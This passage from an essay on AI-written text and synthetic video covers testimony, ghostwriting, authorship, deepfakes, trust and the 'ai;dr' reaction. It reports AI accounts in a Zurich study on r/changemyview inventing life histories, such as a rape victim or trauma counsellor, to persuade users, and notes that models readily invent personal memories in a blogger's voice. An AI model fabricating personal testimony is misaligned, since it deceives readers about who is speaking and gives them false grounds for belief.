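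A moderator replied that the rules were meant to keep posts as testimony. Good posts on the site often report inner experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and editing usually can't turn a report that a model made up into a real one. Nanda then proposed a different test: authors would declare that they stand behind a piece as fully as if every word were their own. He said that he cuts anything the model adds that he considers false testimony. The moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because new users make the same promise every day in posts that are mostly slop, and experienced users had too often misjudged their own posts.

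The moderators nevertheless thought Nanda's posts were fine. One suggested checking whether he would worry if a reader asked about a sentence, "Why are you so confident in this?", because he might find that he had never believed it. That is a good practical test of whether someone has adopted a text. A blogger can make a claim about the world her own by checking it until she could defend it, but no amount of checking makes "I was surprised" true if she wasn't. The wording can also never show readers how she thinks the way her own words would, because it reveals only what she was willing to leave in.

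Adoption therefore restores accountability and the chance to ask questions, but less of the view into another mind. This makes Benson-Tilsen's unqualified conclusion too strong. He concedes part of the point when he says his objection weakens the more the author changes the text. He also argues that anyone who has investigated a subject thoroughly could write something better unaided. That may often be true, but it is a complaint about quality and doesn't settle who vouches for the text.

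On the same forum, an author who posts as Buck published an essay that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude and then heavily edited. The commenter who had contrasted the number with the veterans was worried by its personal remarks, including one about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. Buck then posted the draft he had written before using Claude. It contained those remarks word for word, and the commenter accepted that they were honest. The commenter still thought it was hard to say whether the finished essay counted as AI-generated, but readers could now know that the memory was Buck's without settling that question.

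Benson-Tilsen's readers objected most to the premise that nothing thinks behind the text. Some pointed out that models already looked things up and corrected themselves. He answered that models lacked the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Models have become far more capable since then, and an argument that depends on their limits gets weaker as they improve.

His argument doesn't have to depend on them. Even if the model has a mind, he says, its text "is not your testimony, regardless of whether or not it is 'testimony'." The LessWrong announcement adopts this simpler version, in which it is enough that someone else produced the words. Plagiarism is bad partly for the same reason, because it misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes as well as stealing credit. On this version, a blogger who publishes a chatbot's reflections as her own misleads readers about herself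 even if the chatbot meant every word. But she would also mislead them if she had paid a person to write the reflections.

### Ghostwriters

Ghostwriting is writing text that someone else publishes under their own name. People have long accepted a good deal of it, though it made them uneasy from early on. In *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?*, Emily Hodgson Anderson, a professor of English, traces the word to a 1908 story in a Nebraska newspaper about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. In the late nineteenth century, a sculptor went to court over a claim that his assistant, whom the press called a "ghost", had made works he took credit for. The judge held that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that it became dishonest beyond a certain point. He then had the sculptor make a bust on the spot to prove his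 skill. Scholars could still use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably in the middle of the twentieth century, according to a 1953 article that Anderson cites.

Most ghostwriting does not deceive audiences, because they have some idea it is going on. Few people imagine that a president drafts every speech alone. Books usually name the ghostwriter somewhere, if only as a friend or consultant in the acknowledgements, and sometimes on the cover. Readers still object at times. In 2023, when the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a novel written with a ghostwriter, one person told her on social media that she should be ashamed and that the other woman's name belonged on the cover. That person evidently knew about the ghostwriter and was complaining about credit.

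One difference between a ghostwriter and a chatbot is that a ghostwriter can share the blame, but this matters less than it seems to. Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter for a memoir passage about meeting the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un, and the physician David Agus blamed his for plagiarism in his books. Readers had still trusted the name on the cover, and blaming a ghostwriter didn't make the books more accurate.

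Cost makes a bigger difference. Anderson reports that leading ghostwriters charge mid-six-figure fees. Readers have therefore learned to suspect a ghostwriter behind a celebrity's memoir, but have had no reason to suspect one behind a neighbour's blog. Now the neighbour can use AI to write the blog for free. Ghostwriters also normally work from what the client tells them, whereas a model given too little material will readily invent details such as a childhood memory.

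Neither difference makes using a chatbot fundamentally different from hiring a ghostwriter when judging the named author's honesty. A blogger who secretly paid a human to invent her reflections would mislead her readers just as much as one who used a chatbot. Ghostwriting is therefore a weaker precedent for AI text than its publishers may hope. It supports little beyond cases where the audience roughly knows about the help and the substance comes from the named author.

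Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always satisfy readers either. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about the importance of looking after one another. According to Anderson, small type at the bottom said that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were angry, and Vanderbilt quickly apologised. One student objected that nobody could be bothered to reflect on the message, and the disclaimer supported that objection.

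### The wrong question

In *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work* (2026), an essay he discloses having written mainly with Claude, the blogger drmeta proposes a way to tell tolerable ghostwriting from something worse. He calls the milder wrong "signal fraud". Readers of a ghostwritten memoir overestimate its subject's eloquence, but they are right to assume that the subject was involved, checking drafts and correcting the record. In "frame fraud", the worse wrong, the audience is mistaken about what kind of thing it is judging.

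His main example is the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The publisher Hachette withdrew it in Britain in March 2026 and cancelled the planned American release after an analysis suggested that AI had generated about 78 percent of it. The novel's author denies using AI and blames a freelance editor. Later reporting, which drmeta added in a note, raised doubts about the analysis and about how the story reached the press, so what happened remains unclear. The novelist Olivie Blake, who had praised the book, called it "truly disheartening" to hear that AI might have been involved. In drmeta's reading, she had been responding to a human imagination that may not have been there.

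The distinction is useful, though drmeta doesn't draw it clearly. He says that a novelist who disclosed an AI collaboration would be guilty of signal fraud at worst, but disclosure means there is no fraud. He also seems to assume that a secret human ghostwriter would only distort the signal. A better test is what the reader was trying to find out. If readers want to know how well a financial analyst understands interest rates, and she understands them well, a model that improves her prose at most inflates their opinion of her as a writer. But when they want to know what losing his job was like for a particular man, and a model invented his thoughts about it, the text doesn't contain the answer, so adjusting their opinion won't help.

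drmeta also borrows the comparison with bows. A policy analysis is a crossbow, he argues, so the analyst may let a model write the prose if the research and reasoning are hers and she verifies the result, but in literary fiction the prose itself is a longbow. This stretches the comparison too far. A novel's sentences don't ask anyone to believe them on the novelist's word, and readers can judge them on the page. If readers of *Shy Girl* did lose something, it was probably closer to contact with a maker than to testimony.

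### Senior authors

Scientists regularly put their names to papers without writing a word of them. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses this practice to defend AI drafting. In its example, Professor Smith gives her postdoctoral researcher, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some key citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and references before adding her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model in place of Charlie. The paper argues that Smith is an author, so Jones must be one too, because her contribution is identical.

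The claim about Smith rests on the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many fields follow. An author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft it or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Someone can meet all four conditions without typing any of the text. Critics could reject those rules, but Hurshman and colleagues point out that many scientists would then lose credit for their work. One paper from 2021, for example, had more than 15,000 authors.

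The professors most likely differ in responsibility. Smith can share it with her postdoc, but Jones can't share it with a model that sometimes invents references, so she has to vouch for every part of the paper herself. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that if Jones does this properly, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's. They also argue that Jones may give the model's sentences her own intention to communicate when she reviews them and accepts them as what she wants to say. This is their answer to the objection that such sentences carry no one's intention.

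The argument shows that a person can be the real author of a text drafted by a machine, and it fits Moran's idea that responsibility is what counts. It is a much weaker defense of someone who hides the machine's role, because both professors state who did what. Jones also adds a note on her use of AI, and Hurshman and colleagues think she should, to avoid misleading readers. They limit the argument to research and say that using a model may conflict more deeply with authorship in literary prose and poetry, where finding the words is much of the work. A personal blog is closer to literature in this respect, and its readers don't know of any custom in which the person named in the byline supervises while someone else writes.

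Even in science, the custom that a name shows who did the work may be weakening. A single name on a paper used to indicate that one researcher had done the work alone. *Return of the solo author* (2026) presents evidence that researchers are returning to solo authorship as models take over work that coauthors used to do, and concludes that authorship no longer reliably shows who contributed what. Readers may eventually learn to take a lone name to mean only that this person answers for the paper, but until then many will wrongly believe that the person did all the work.

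### Invented lives

An experiment on Reddit shows why inventing a person behind the word "I" is worse than not saying who wrote the text. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts supported their arguments with made-up life histories. One posed as a male rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and many users were furious.

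The researchers kept quiet about the AI on a forum whose rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and their accounts also made false statements about people who didn't exist. An account that argued about policing without claiming a personal history would still have broken the rules and misled people who assumed they were debating a person, but readers could have judged the argument for themselves. Once the account claimed to be a Black man speaking from experience, it gave readers a further, fake reason to be persuaded. Readers couldn't check claims like this, and decency discouraged them from asking for proof from someone who said they had been raped.

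The researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand before posting it. Under Nanda's test, that might have mattered if the comments had contained only claims about the world. But review could not make the life histories true, because the people they described did not exist. The lies would have been just as false if a human had written them. People told such lies online long before chatbots existed, but AI made it easier to tell them in bulk.

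A clear label would have solved both problems. If each comment had begun by saying that an AI wrote it, nobody would have taken the counsellor's years of practice as fact. An unlabelled "I" leads readers to believe such claims, and it is common in far more ordinary settings than a secret experiment. A model asked for a friendly post in a blogger's voice may well write that she has been thinking about the subject for weeks, or that a reader's email made her laugh. If the blogger knows that neither happened and publishes the sentences anyway, she has told her readers two small lies in addition to leaving out a label.

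## What a realistic video leads viewers to believe

A blogger who writes that a reader's email made her laugh asks her readers to take her word for it. People who watch a realistic video seem to see what happened for themselves, so they don't think they are taking anyone's word.

Viewers may believe that the event in the video happened, that the person on screen exists and is really speaking, and that a person made the video. AI can make any one of these beliefs false while the other two remain true.

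Suppose a woman films herself describing rabbits that she says visited her garden last night, then cuts to a generated clip of them. She is really speaking, and she wrote and edited the video, but no rabbits came. Now suppose a journalist writes an accurate report about a flood, illustrates it with real footage and has a synthetic presenter read it out. The flood happened and a person made the report, but the presenter whom viewers may warm to doesn't exist. Finally, suppose a man reads out a chatbot's script over real footage of the same flood. The flood and the speaker are real, but no person worked out what to say. Somebody filmed the water, so the belief that a person made the video is only partly false. How much that matters depends on whether viewers came for the pictures or the commentary.

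Readers of a blog post also form beliefs about who made it and whose voice it is in. Video differs most from text in how strongly it persuades people that an event took place.

### Why people trust recordings

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that we see through photographs to the things in them, much as we see the moon through a telescope. When we look at old family photographs, he wrote, "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves".

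Walton's argument is based on how photographs depend on their subjects. If your great-grandmother had been smiling, her photograph would show a smile, whatever the photographer believed about her mood. A painter would have had to notice the smile first, and might have added a scar after misremembering one. Walton also thought that photographs lead to the same kinds of mistake as eyesight does. Someone looking at a photograph might mistake a house for a barn because the buildings look similar, while someone reading a description might misread "house" as "horse" because the words are spelled similarly.

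Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, object that seeing something also involves getting information about where it is relative to you. Mirrors and telescopes provide this information, but photographs don't. If you carry a photograph of your grandmother across the room, her position relative to you changes but the picture stays the same. Cohen and Meskin may well be right that looking at a photograph isn't literally seeing. But Magnus (2023) points out in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* that Walton's contrast with painting still holds, because a photograph doesn't depend on what anyone believed about its subject.

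Magnus also asks whether this is true of AI-generated images, and the answer isn't obvious. If Abraham Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, his photographs would show it, and so would pictures of him from a model trained on those photographs, even if the person typing the prompt didn't know about the nose. But image models also make mistakes that eyes never make. When Magnus asked one for "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a funny hat, the man in the picture didn't look much like Lincoln. A generated clip of rabbits has a more basic defect as evidence, because nothing in it depends on what was in a particular garden on a particular night, though the look of the fur may depend on rabbits that somebody once filmed.

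Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings also help keep testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording exposes a false account. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his secret recording system revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work as a deterrent, because people describe public events more carefully when they know that a camera may have been running. Deepfakes, which are fake recordings made with AI, weaken this deterrent by letting liars dismiss true recordings as fake. Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings at all than that they will believe fakes.

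Photographs have long misled people without causing such a collapse. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire, who admitted sixty years later that they had posed cardboard cut-outs. Rini replies that people have been able to check doubtful photographs against video, but have nothing comparable to check video against.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that our trust in recordings depends less on the camera than Rini thinks. We trust recordings, he thinks, because we rely on the people who make, edit and share them to follow certain rules. Altering news photographs has been easy for decades, but news photographers who do it face punishment. If he is right, footage from a newsroom with strict rules can stay trustworthy however good the fakes become. His argument gives us much less reason to trust videos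 from an anonymous TikTok account, whose owner has no editor and little to lose.

The philosopher Don Fallis describes the damage from deepfakes as a loss of information. He compares them to harmless king snakes that have the colouring of venomous coral snakes. Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes* that the colouring gives a predator less information about whether a snake is dangerous in places where the harmless mimics also live. Similarly, a video is good evidence of an event only if the video is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't.

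If *E* is the event and *V* is the existence of the video, Bayes' rule gives the odds of *E* after watching as the odds beforehand multiplied by *P*(*V* | *E*) / *P*(*V* | not *E*). Suppose you put the odds that a mayor took a bribe at 1 to 10, and then see a video of it that is 100 times as likely to exist if she is guilty as if she is innocent. The odds become 10 to 1. If easier fakery makes such a video ten times as likely as before to exist when she is innocent, the odds rise only to even.

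Fallis told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, videos will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". The arithmetic suggests that the evidential value of videos would decline gradually and fall to that of a drawing only in the worst case. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Atencia-Linares objects that even if deepfakes make false alarms more likely, the resulting threat to knowledge might be negligible.

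Harris argues that only convincing and relevant fakes weaken a video as evidence, so the damage is likely to be uneven. Fake speeches by politicians don't make a friend's holiday video less believable, for example. But some kinds of video have already lost credibility. According to GovTech's *What genre of fake AI videos is currently fooling the Internet?*, fake clips of animals on home security cameras have become a genre. Anyone whose camera really did film rabbits on a trampoline would now have trouble convincing people that the video is real.

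### Rabbits and a stolen monologue

The best-known clip of this kind seems to show rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night. The account @rachelthecatlovers posted it on TikTok on 27 July 2025 with the words "Just checked the home security cam". It had more than 57 million views within a day, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025), and nearly 230 million by 4 August, according to CCStartup's *TikTok’s ‘unknowing bunny’ song pits human creativity against AI illusion* (2025). The CCStartup article treats the later figure as the number of people the clip tricked, which must be too high, since some people watched more than once and others weren't fooled.

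The clip contains visible signs that it was AI-generated, since one rabbit vanishes partway through and another changes shape. PetaPixel's *People Are Falling for an AI Video of Bunnies Bouncing* (2025) notes that the security-camera style made such flaws harder to spot. Many viewers posted about feeling tricked, and Know Your Meme's *AI Bunnies Jumping on a Trampoline Video* notes that they often called it the first time AI video had fooled them. In *For the first time, millennials were fooled en-masse by AI generated video*, Gijs recalls finding the clip cute and not looking for signs of AI, since rabbits like jumping. The songwriter Oliver Richman told Mashable that he was "certainly fooled".

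The post's caption was false too. Nobody had found those rabbits by checking a security camera, so if the person who posted the clip knew where it came from, the caption was a lie in the strict sense. The murky night footage served as false evidence for it, much as a generated portrait does for an invented nurse.

In another case from July 2025, Alex Hendricks came across two TikTok videos in a row about a supposed conspiracy involving an incinerator in Florida. The monologues were identical, but the voices sounded different. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken* (2025) reports that someone had used AI to copy a real creator's monologue. A person had come up with the words in the copy, but viewers were wrong if they thought they were hearing that person speak.

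Hendricks was more alarmed than fooled. He noticed the copying because TikTok happened to show him both videos together. He posted a video pointing it out, but hardly anyone watched it. He said AI had already made him sceptical, but this "felt new and crazy". He now tells everyone not to believe anything they see and to cross-reference everything.

### Why a harmless fake can upset people

The monologue's real author had an obvious grievance. It is harder to say how the rabbit video harmed anyone, since nobody lost money or made a bad decision by believing the rabbits were real.

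People's delight may have depended on the event being real. Viewers who believed the clip thought they had learned something charming about the world, namely that rabbits will come and play on a trampoline left out at night. When they found out that a model had made the clip, the images were as cute as before, but viewers no longer had a reason to think rabbits do this. People feel a similar disappointment when a friend admits to making up a funny story, even if it was told well, because much of the fun was in thinking it had happened.

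If this is the whole explanation, viewers would never have felt the delight if a label had told them from the start that the rabbits were artificial. Those who were fooled at least enjoyed the clip for a while. Some may think that leaves them better off, but others would rather not have had a pleasure that depended on a mistake, especially if they had already sent the clip to their friends as real.

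Embarrassment probably explains much of why viewers react so strongly. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* describes a generation that had thought itself immune to AI fakes, and PetaPixel quotes the outlet on how shocked people were after expecting such videos to fool only their parents. But people can be embarrassed by a mistake without anyone having wronged them, as when a visitor to a wax museum asks a dummy for directions.

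The engineering lecturer Jeremy Grifski connects embarrassment with grievance in The Renegade Coder's *People Don’t Like to Be Deceived (by AI)*. He writes that deception is painful because it signals that the other person thinks you're stupid and expects to get away with it. This fits a friend who lies to your face better than a stranger posting to millions, who has no opinion of you in particular. But a stranger can still have contempt for an audience, and a caption that falsely attributes a video to a security camera is some evidence of it.

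People may also be upset because they can no longer trust the next video. This best explains Hendricks's reaction, since he saw through the copying and was disturbed anyway. It also explains why, as 404 Media reports, a video of rabbits made people worry about online scams. Viewers who can't spot a fake even when a rabbit disappears on screen have reason to doubt that they would notice a fake bank manager. Grifski thinks the most sinister effect of being deceived is that you begin to distrust honest work. His example is a video about an elderly shoemaker who he isn't sure exists.

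An experiment with news photographs suggests that this distrust extends to genuine pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the UK the same article with either a real agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. When neither picture had a label or credit, 47.2 percent of those who saw the real photograph said it was AI-generated, as did 45.8 percent of those who saw the AI image. They had to answer yes or no, and as a group they did no better than chance. Crediting the photographer reduced the share who mistook the real photograph for AI only slightly, to 42.9 percent.

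Participants who thought the photograph was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers conclude that the belief caused this, but they didn't randomly assign beliefs, and some participants may have suspected the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet. The figures for how often participants mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones are more reliable, and they show that other people's fakes already harm honest photographers. The study used still images, so the rates for video could be different.

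The same viewer could feel all three reactions. Not everyone who believes a fake ends up upset, though. Richman, who was writing a new song every day, made the news about the rabbits the subject of that day's song.

### Cartoons and special effects

People have long enjoyed films of things that never happened. In the 1994 film *Forrest Gump*, President Lyndon Johnson appears to present the Medal of Honor to a character played by Tom Hanks. The shot is realistic, but audiences knew that the film was fiction and that studios use special effects, so it gave them no false belief about the president and no reason to feel fooled afterwards.

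Realism alone therefore doesn't explain why viewers feel fooled. The way someone presents a video matters at least as much. If somebody posted the film's medal scene as archive footage, it would mislead people. If the rabbits had appeared in a trailer for an animated film, viewers could have admired the bounce of the trampoline without believing the scene was real.

A video can mislead viewers even if its maker thinks of it as fiction, when they have no way to tell. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. The party later said it had only meant to start a conversation, but Rini notes that some commenters seem to have believed the video. Cinema is a long-established setting where audiences expect invention, but people scrolling through social media have no such guide, because a fake video of a rabbit can appear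 between a neighbour's real dog and a real news report. Rini also points out that people used to know that a convincing fake video took a studio's time, money and talent, so they had little reason to suspect that anyone had faked a clip from a stranger's garden.

Viewers of a cartoon don't believe that its events happened or that its characters exist, but they may well believe that a person drew it. They might admire an animator's patience in spending weeks on a rabbit's ears, and they would be mistaken if a model had generated the whole film in minutes.

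## Trust, effort and contact with a maker

People who learn they were wrong about how a cartoon was made are usually surprised or mildly disappointed, but readers of AI text often react as if someone has wronged them. In *A Silver Lining of Slop*, Stephen Brennan (2026) describes noticing partway through a text that no human wrote it. Brennan feels frustration at the wasted time, annoyance at not having seen it sooner, and anger "with whatever human had a hand in it". A sudden downpour can cause similar frustration and annoyance, but people feel anger like Brennan's only when they think someone is to blame.

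### Trusting a person and relying on a thing

The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there. They no longer trust strangers to leave the food alone, but they can rely on new security guards to scare poisoners off. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will towards you, which involves accepting that they could harm you if it is missing. People who trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he wouldn't have let them down.

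According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, Richard Holton thought that trust differs from reliance because it involves treating someone as a person who is responsible for their actions, and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail you. In one of his examples, a climber can grab either a rope or a partner's hand and thinks the two equally reliable. The climber still has a reason to take the hand, because this act of trust brings the two people a little closer.

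The example also applies to a reader who follows a blogger's advice about grief or money and later learns that a model wrote it. The advice may have been as reliable as a person's, so the reader may have come to no harm, but they were wrong to believe that a person was helping them.

Holton's view draws on P. F. Strawson's account of reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment or gratitude that respond to how another person has treated us. Strawson pointed out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if it was contempt. He added that sometimes the attitude is most or all of the injury, as with deliberate rudeness or studied indifference.

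This explains why an accurate and readable post can still offend people. The web developer Stefan Judis quotes a blogger named Pablo, who finds it "so rude and careless" to make a person read machine text because its publisher was too lazy to write. Pablo objects to how little the publisher seems to have valued the reader's time, not to errors in the text.

Strawson's account also explains why readers get angry at the publisher and hardly ever at the AI. He distinguished involvement with other people from what he called the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat or avoid. This attitude can include fear or pity but not resentment, and Strawson wrote that you can fight someone you regard in this way but can't quarrel with them. Most people regard a language model in much the same way. They may dislike its prose, but they don't think it owed them anything.

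The model's exemption from resentment doesn't extend to publishers. Some excuses, such as "she didn't know", show that a responsible person meant no disrespect on this occasion. Others, such as "he's only a child", show that someone isn't a proper target of resentment at all. The Martello editors could say they didn't know if a contributor fooled them. But "the AI wrote it" is neither kind of excuse for a publisher who knew that and chose to run the piece under a human name.

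### Trusting a blogger you have never met

It may seem odd to say that readers trust a blogger who doesn't know they exist, especially when many readers show little interest in the blogger. Thomas (2025), in *It's still worth blogging in the age of AI*, reports that a link from the forum Hacker News brought about 35,000 visits to his site in a day, but fewer than 300 (under one percent) to his "About" page. He considers this normal, since people come for something useful and then move on.

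Thomas's figures show that few readers form a relationship with a blogger, but people can trust without one. Baier's examples include asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city and falling asleep on a train among other passengers. She thought people can trust without noticing it, and without the trusted person knowing. She wrote that we notice trust as we notice air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted. A reader who never opens the "About" page may take for granted that a person wrote the post. If so, a disclosure on that page, such as Fyodor's, will reach very few of the people who need it.

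Some philosophers hold a stricter view, described in the Stanford entry, that you trust people only if you expect them to treat your reliance on them as a reason to do what you are relying on them to do. They therefore have to know that you are relying on them. A blogger can't know this about each visitor, but one who addresses readers as "you" and asks for subscriptions knows that some people are relying on the blog, and that may be enough.

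Katherine Hawley held that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. They needn't have made the commitment to you. If your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do so. Likewise, a stranger can trust a blogger to have written a post if publishing it under their own name commits the blogger to having written it. Readers and publishers disagree about whether it does. According to the Stanford entry, Hawley's account may give little guidance when a commitment is only implicit. The case is clearer when a newsletter has openly promised its writer's own reflections.

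Even when readers trust a blogger, "betrayed" may be too strong a word. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that philosophers have overlooked Baier's phrase "or at least let down". If you ask a stranger the time and get the wrong answer, you misplaced your trust, but nobody betrayed you. An author who misses a journal's deadline has let the editor down, but one who sends the promised paper to a rival journal may have betrayed the editor, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. On this account, betrayal is possible only in relationships that depend on loyalty.

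By that standard, a visitor who arrives from a search engine and leaves after five minutes can be let down at most. Someone who sends a heartfelt message to their partner, who then pastes it into a chatbot, has a much better claim to feel betrayed, because partners owe each other a kind of attention that they can't delegate. A subscriber who has followed one writer for years is somewhere in between. Casual readers who say they feel betrayed are probably exaggerating how close they were to the writer. They may still have a grievance, because letting someone down, like betraying them, is something one person does to another.

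Readers already have little trust in some of the places where AI-generated content appears. In *Reciprocal human investment*, Rob Horning (2024) argues that the spaces most open to machine-made material are those that advertising and other inauthentic content had already taken over. Few people read a promotional email as a message from someone who wishes them well, so readers lose little when a model writes it. Horning also argues that communication feels real when people on both sides put something of themselves into it, and that generated content will make it harder to tell when they have done so.

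### What a long post used to show

Readers can't observe a stranger's good will, so they look for signs of it, and effort used to be one. A careful 2,000-word post took most people several hours to write, which discouraged those who had nothing in particular to say and didn't much care about saying it. A long post was therefore fair evidence that the writer thought its contents worth those hours, though it never proved that the post was good. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative only while the effort required deters people who lack the quality in question, and now anyone can generate 2,000 words in a minute.

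To take an example with invented numbers, suppose any post takes ten minutes to read, a good post gives the reader a benefit worth 30 minutes of their time, and a bad one gives nothing. If *p* is the share of posts that are good, the average net benefit of reading a post is 30*p* − 10 minutes, so the reader breaks even when a third of posts are good.

At first, people write 50 posts by hand, and 40 of them (80 percent) are good. A reader who opens one at random gains 14 minutes on average. Then people with little to say generate another 110 posts, all bad and none labelled. The 40 good posts are still there, but they now make up only 25 percent of the 160 posts, and a reader who opens one at random loses two and a half minutes on average.

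An honest label on the generated posts would bring the gain back to 14 minutes, because the reader could skip them. Without labels, a reader who could recognise a bad post after one minute would still gain about four minutes per post. Fluent machine prose makes bad posts harder to recognise, because readers used to be able to identify many of them by clumsy writing in the first paragraph.

The loss in this example depends on the assumption that the generated posts are bad. If half of them were good, 95 of the 160 posts would be worth reading, and the reader would gain nearly eight minutes per post. If the generated posts were as good as the handwritten ones, the reader would again gain 14 minutes per post and have far more posts to choose from. So the argument from wasted attention is strong against careless generation but gets weaker as the generated posts improve.

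### "AI; didn't read"

In 2026 this complaint gained a slogan, "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read"), a play on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Leon Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces it to a September 2024 joke on the social network Mastodon. It caught on in February 2026, after a developer used it about a researcher's long resignation letter and a programmer who goes by Sid wrote a blog post about it. Frank Landymore, in *There's a Grim New Expression*, quotes Sid's question: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

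The question rests partly on the point about signals, that text nobody took trouble over will probably be poor. It is also a demand for fairness, that readers shouldn't have to put in more effort than the writer did. Furze describes "ai;dr" as the judgement that nobody put in the effort of writing a text, so the reader owes it nothing. Alberto Romero, whose reaction to the Fyodor essay was divided, makes a similar argument in *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*. He describes reading as a contract in which the writer gives thought and the reader gives time, and asks why anyone would spend twenty minutes on a text that took forty-five seconds and a poor prompt.

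The obvious reply is that readers benefit from the result, however much effort went into it. Someone with a leaking tap wants instructions that stop the leak, and it doesn't help them to know that the plumber agonised over the wording. Literature doesn't require toil either. Romero points out that nobody dismisses Dostoevsky for writing some of his best stories in an afternoon, or Nietzsche for disliking revision. He concludes that readers want a writer to have intention but don't need the writer to have struggled.

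Andy Budd (2026), in *If you can't be bothered to write it*, argues that requiring individuals to craft every sentence by hand protects access for the well-resourced more than it protects the craft of writing, since senior leaders have always had speechwriters and communications teams. When he ran the design company Clearleft, he could spend a day or two on an article, and colleagues restructured his drafts and rewrote weak sections. This was especially helpful because he has mild dyslexia. He now works alone and dictates his thoughts to ChatGPT to get a rough draft. He sometimes goes back and forth with it a few dozen times, which can take a few hours.

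Budd is right that typing has no special value, and his argument is a serious objection to refusing all AI-assisted text. But he and Sid disagree less than it seems, because both want a person's thought. Budd places the value of a piece in the thinking, judgement and experience behind it, and Sid calls writing the most direct window into how someone thinks. They disagree about whether people who don't write the sentences still supply that thought, and Budd's working method suggests that some do.

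Readers can't see the work a writer puts into using AI carefully. Furze compares such writers to the participants in Elizabeth Newton's experiment who tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song for listeners to identify. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and expected listeners to name it half the time, but listeners named it 3 times out of 120. Similarly, a writer who has rejected dozens of a model's suggestions remembers that work, but the reader sees only prose that sounds like a model's. People who use AI carefully therefore have the most to gain from explaining how they worked, although some readers will stop reading at the first mention of AI.

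"Ai;dr" also works badly as a rule for choosing what to read. Romero argues that the people most eager to use it are the worst at spotting AI text, because people learn to do that by using the tools. He doesn't expect a boycott to work either, since producers value speed too much to stop. He closes by telling his readers that, to a degree they would rather not know, he is AI and they have just read him. This supports his point that readers can't tell, but disclosing at the end comes too late for readers who would have declined, because they have already spent the twenty minutes.

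The reply about results fails when effort is part of what one person gives another. A birthday letter matters partly because a friend thought about you for half an hour. If a model produced the same letter in ten seconds, that attention would be missing. The point applies more weakly to most blog posts, which aren't addressed to anyone in particular. It applies most strongly when a writer thanks readers for their company and asks them to pay for it.

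### Company, and Kant's nightingale

Some readers come to a blog for company. Brennan thinks the whole point of a blog is for a person to share thoughts and opinions, and that even technical blogs stand out for their voice and their authors' reasons for writing. Michael Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, argues more broadly in *Feeding on Illusions* that to encounter a painting or a poem is to encounter another person, and that someone who asks what the work means is also asking its maker. A reader who wants this encounter is looking for something other than testimony, because a poem may contain no claims to believe.

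Sacasas borrows an image from Ursula Le Guin, by way of the writer Mandy Brown. A hungry young woman asks a wizard to conjure some food. He tells her that he could, but that people who eat illusions end up hungrier than before. Brown thinks machine-made work has the same effect, and Sacasas believes we can confirm this by paying attention to how we feel afterwards.

That may be true of an evening spent scrolling through slop, but it doesn't fit the people who feel deceived. Ruth Gaskovski was moved by the Fyodor essay and felt creeped out only when she learned how it was made. If it left her unsatisfied, she didn't notice until then. Her reaction came from having been wrong about whether there was a person behind the essay, not from a feeling the text had failed to produce.

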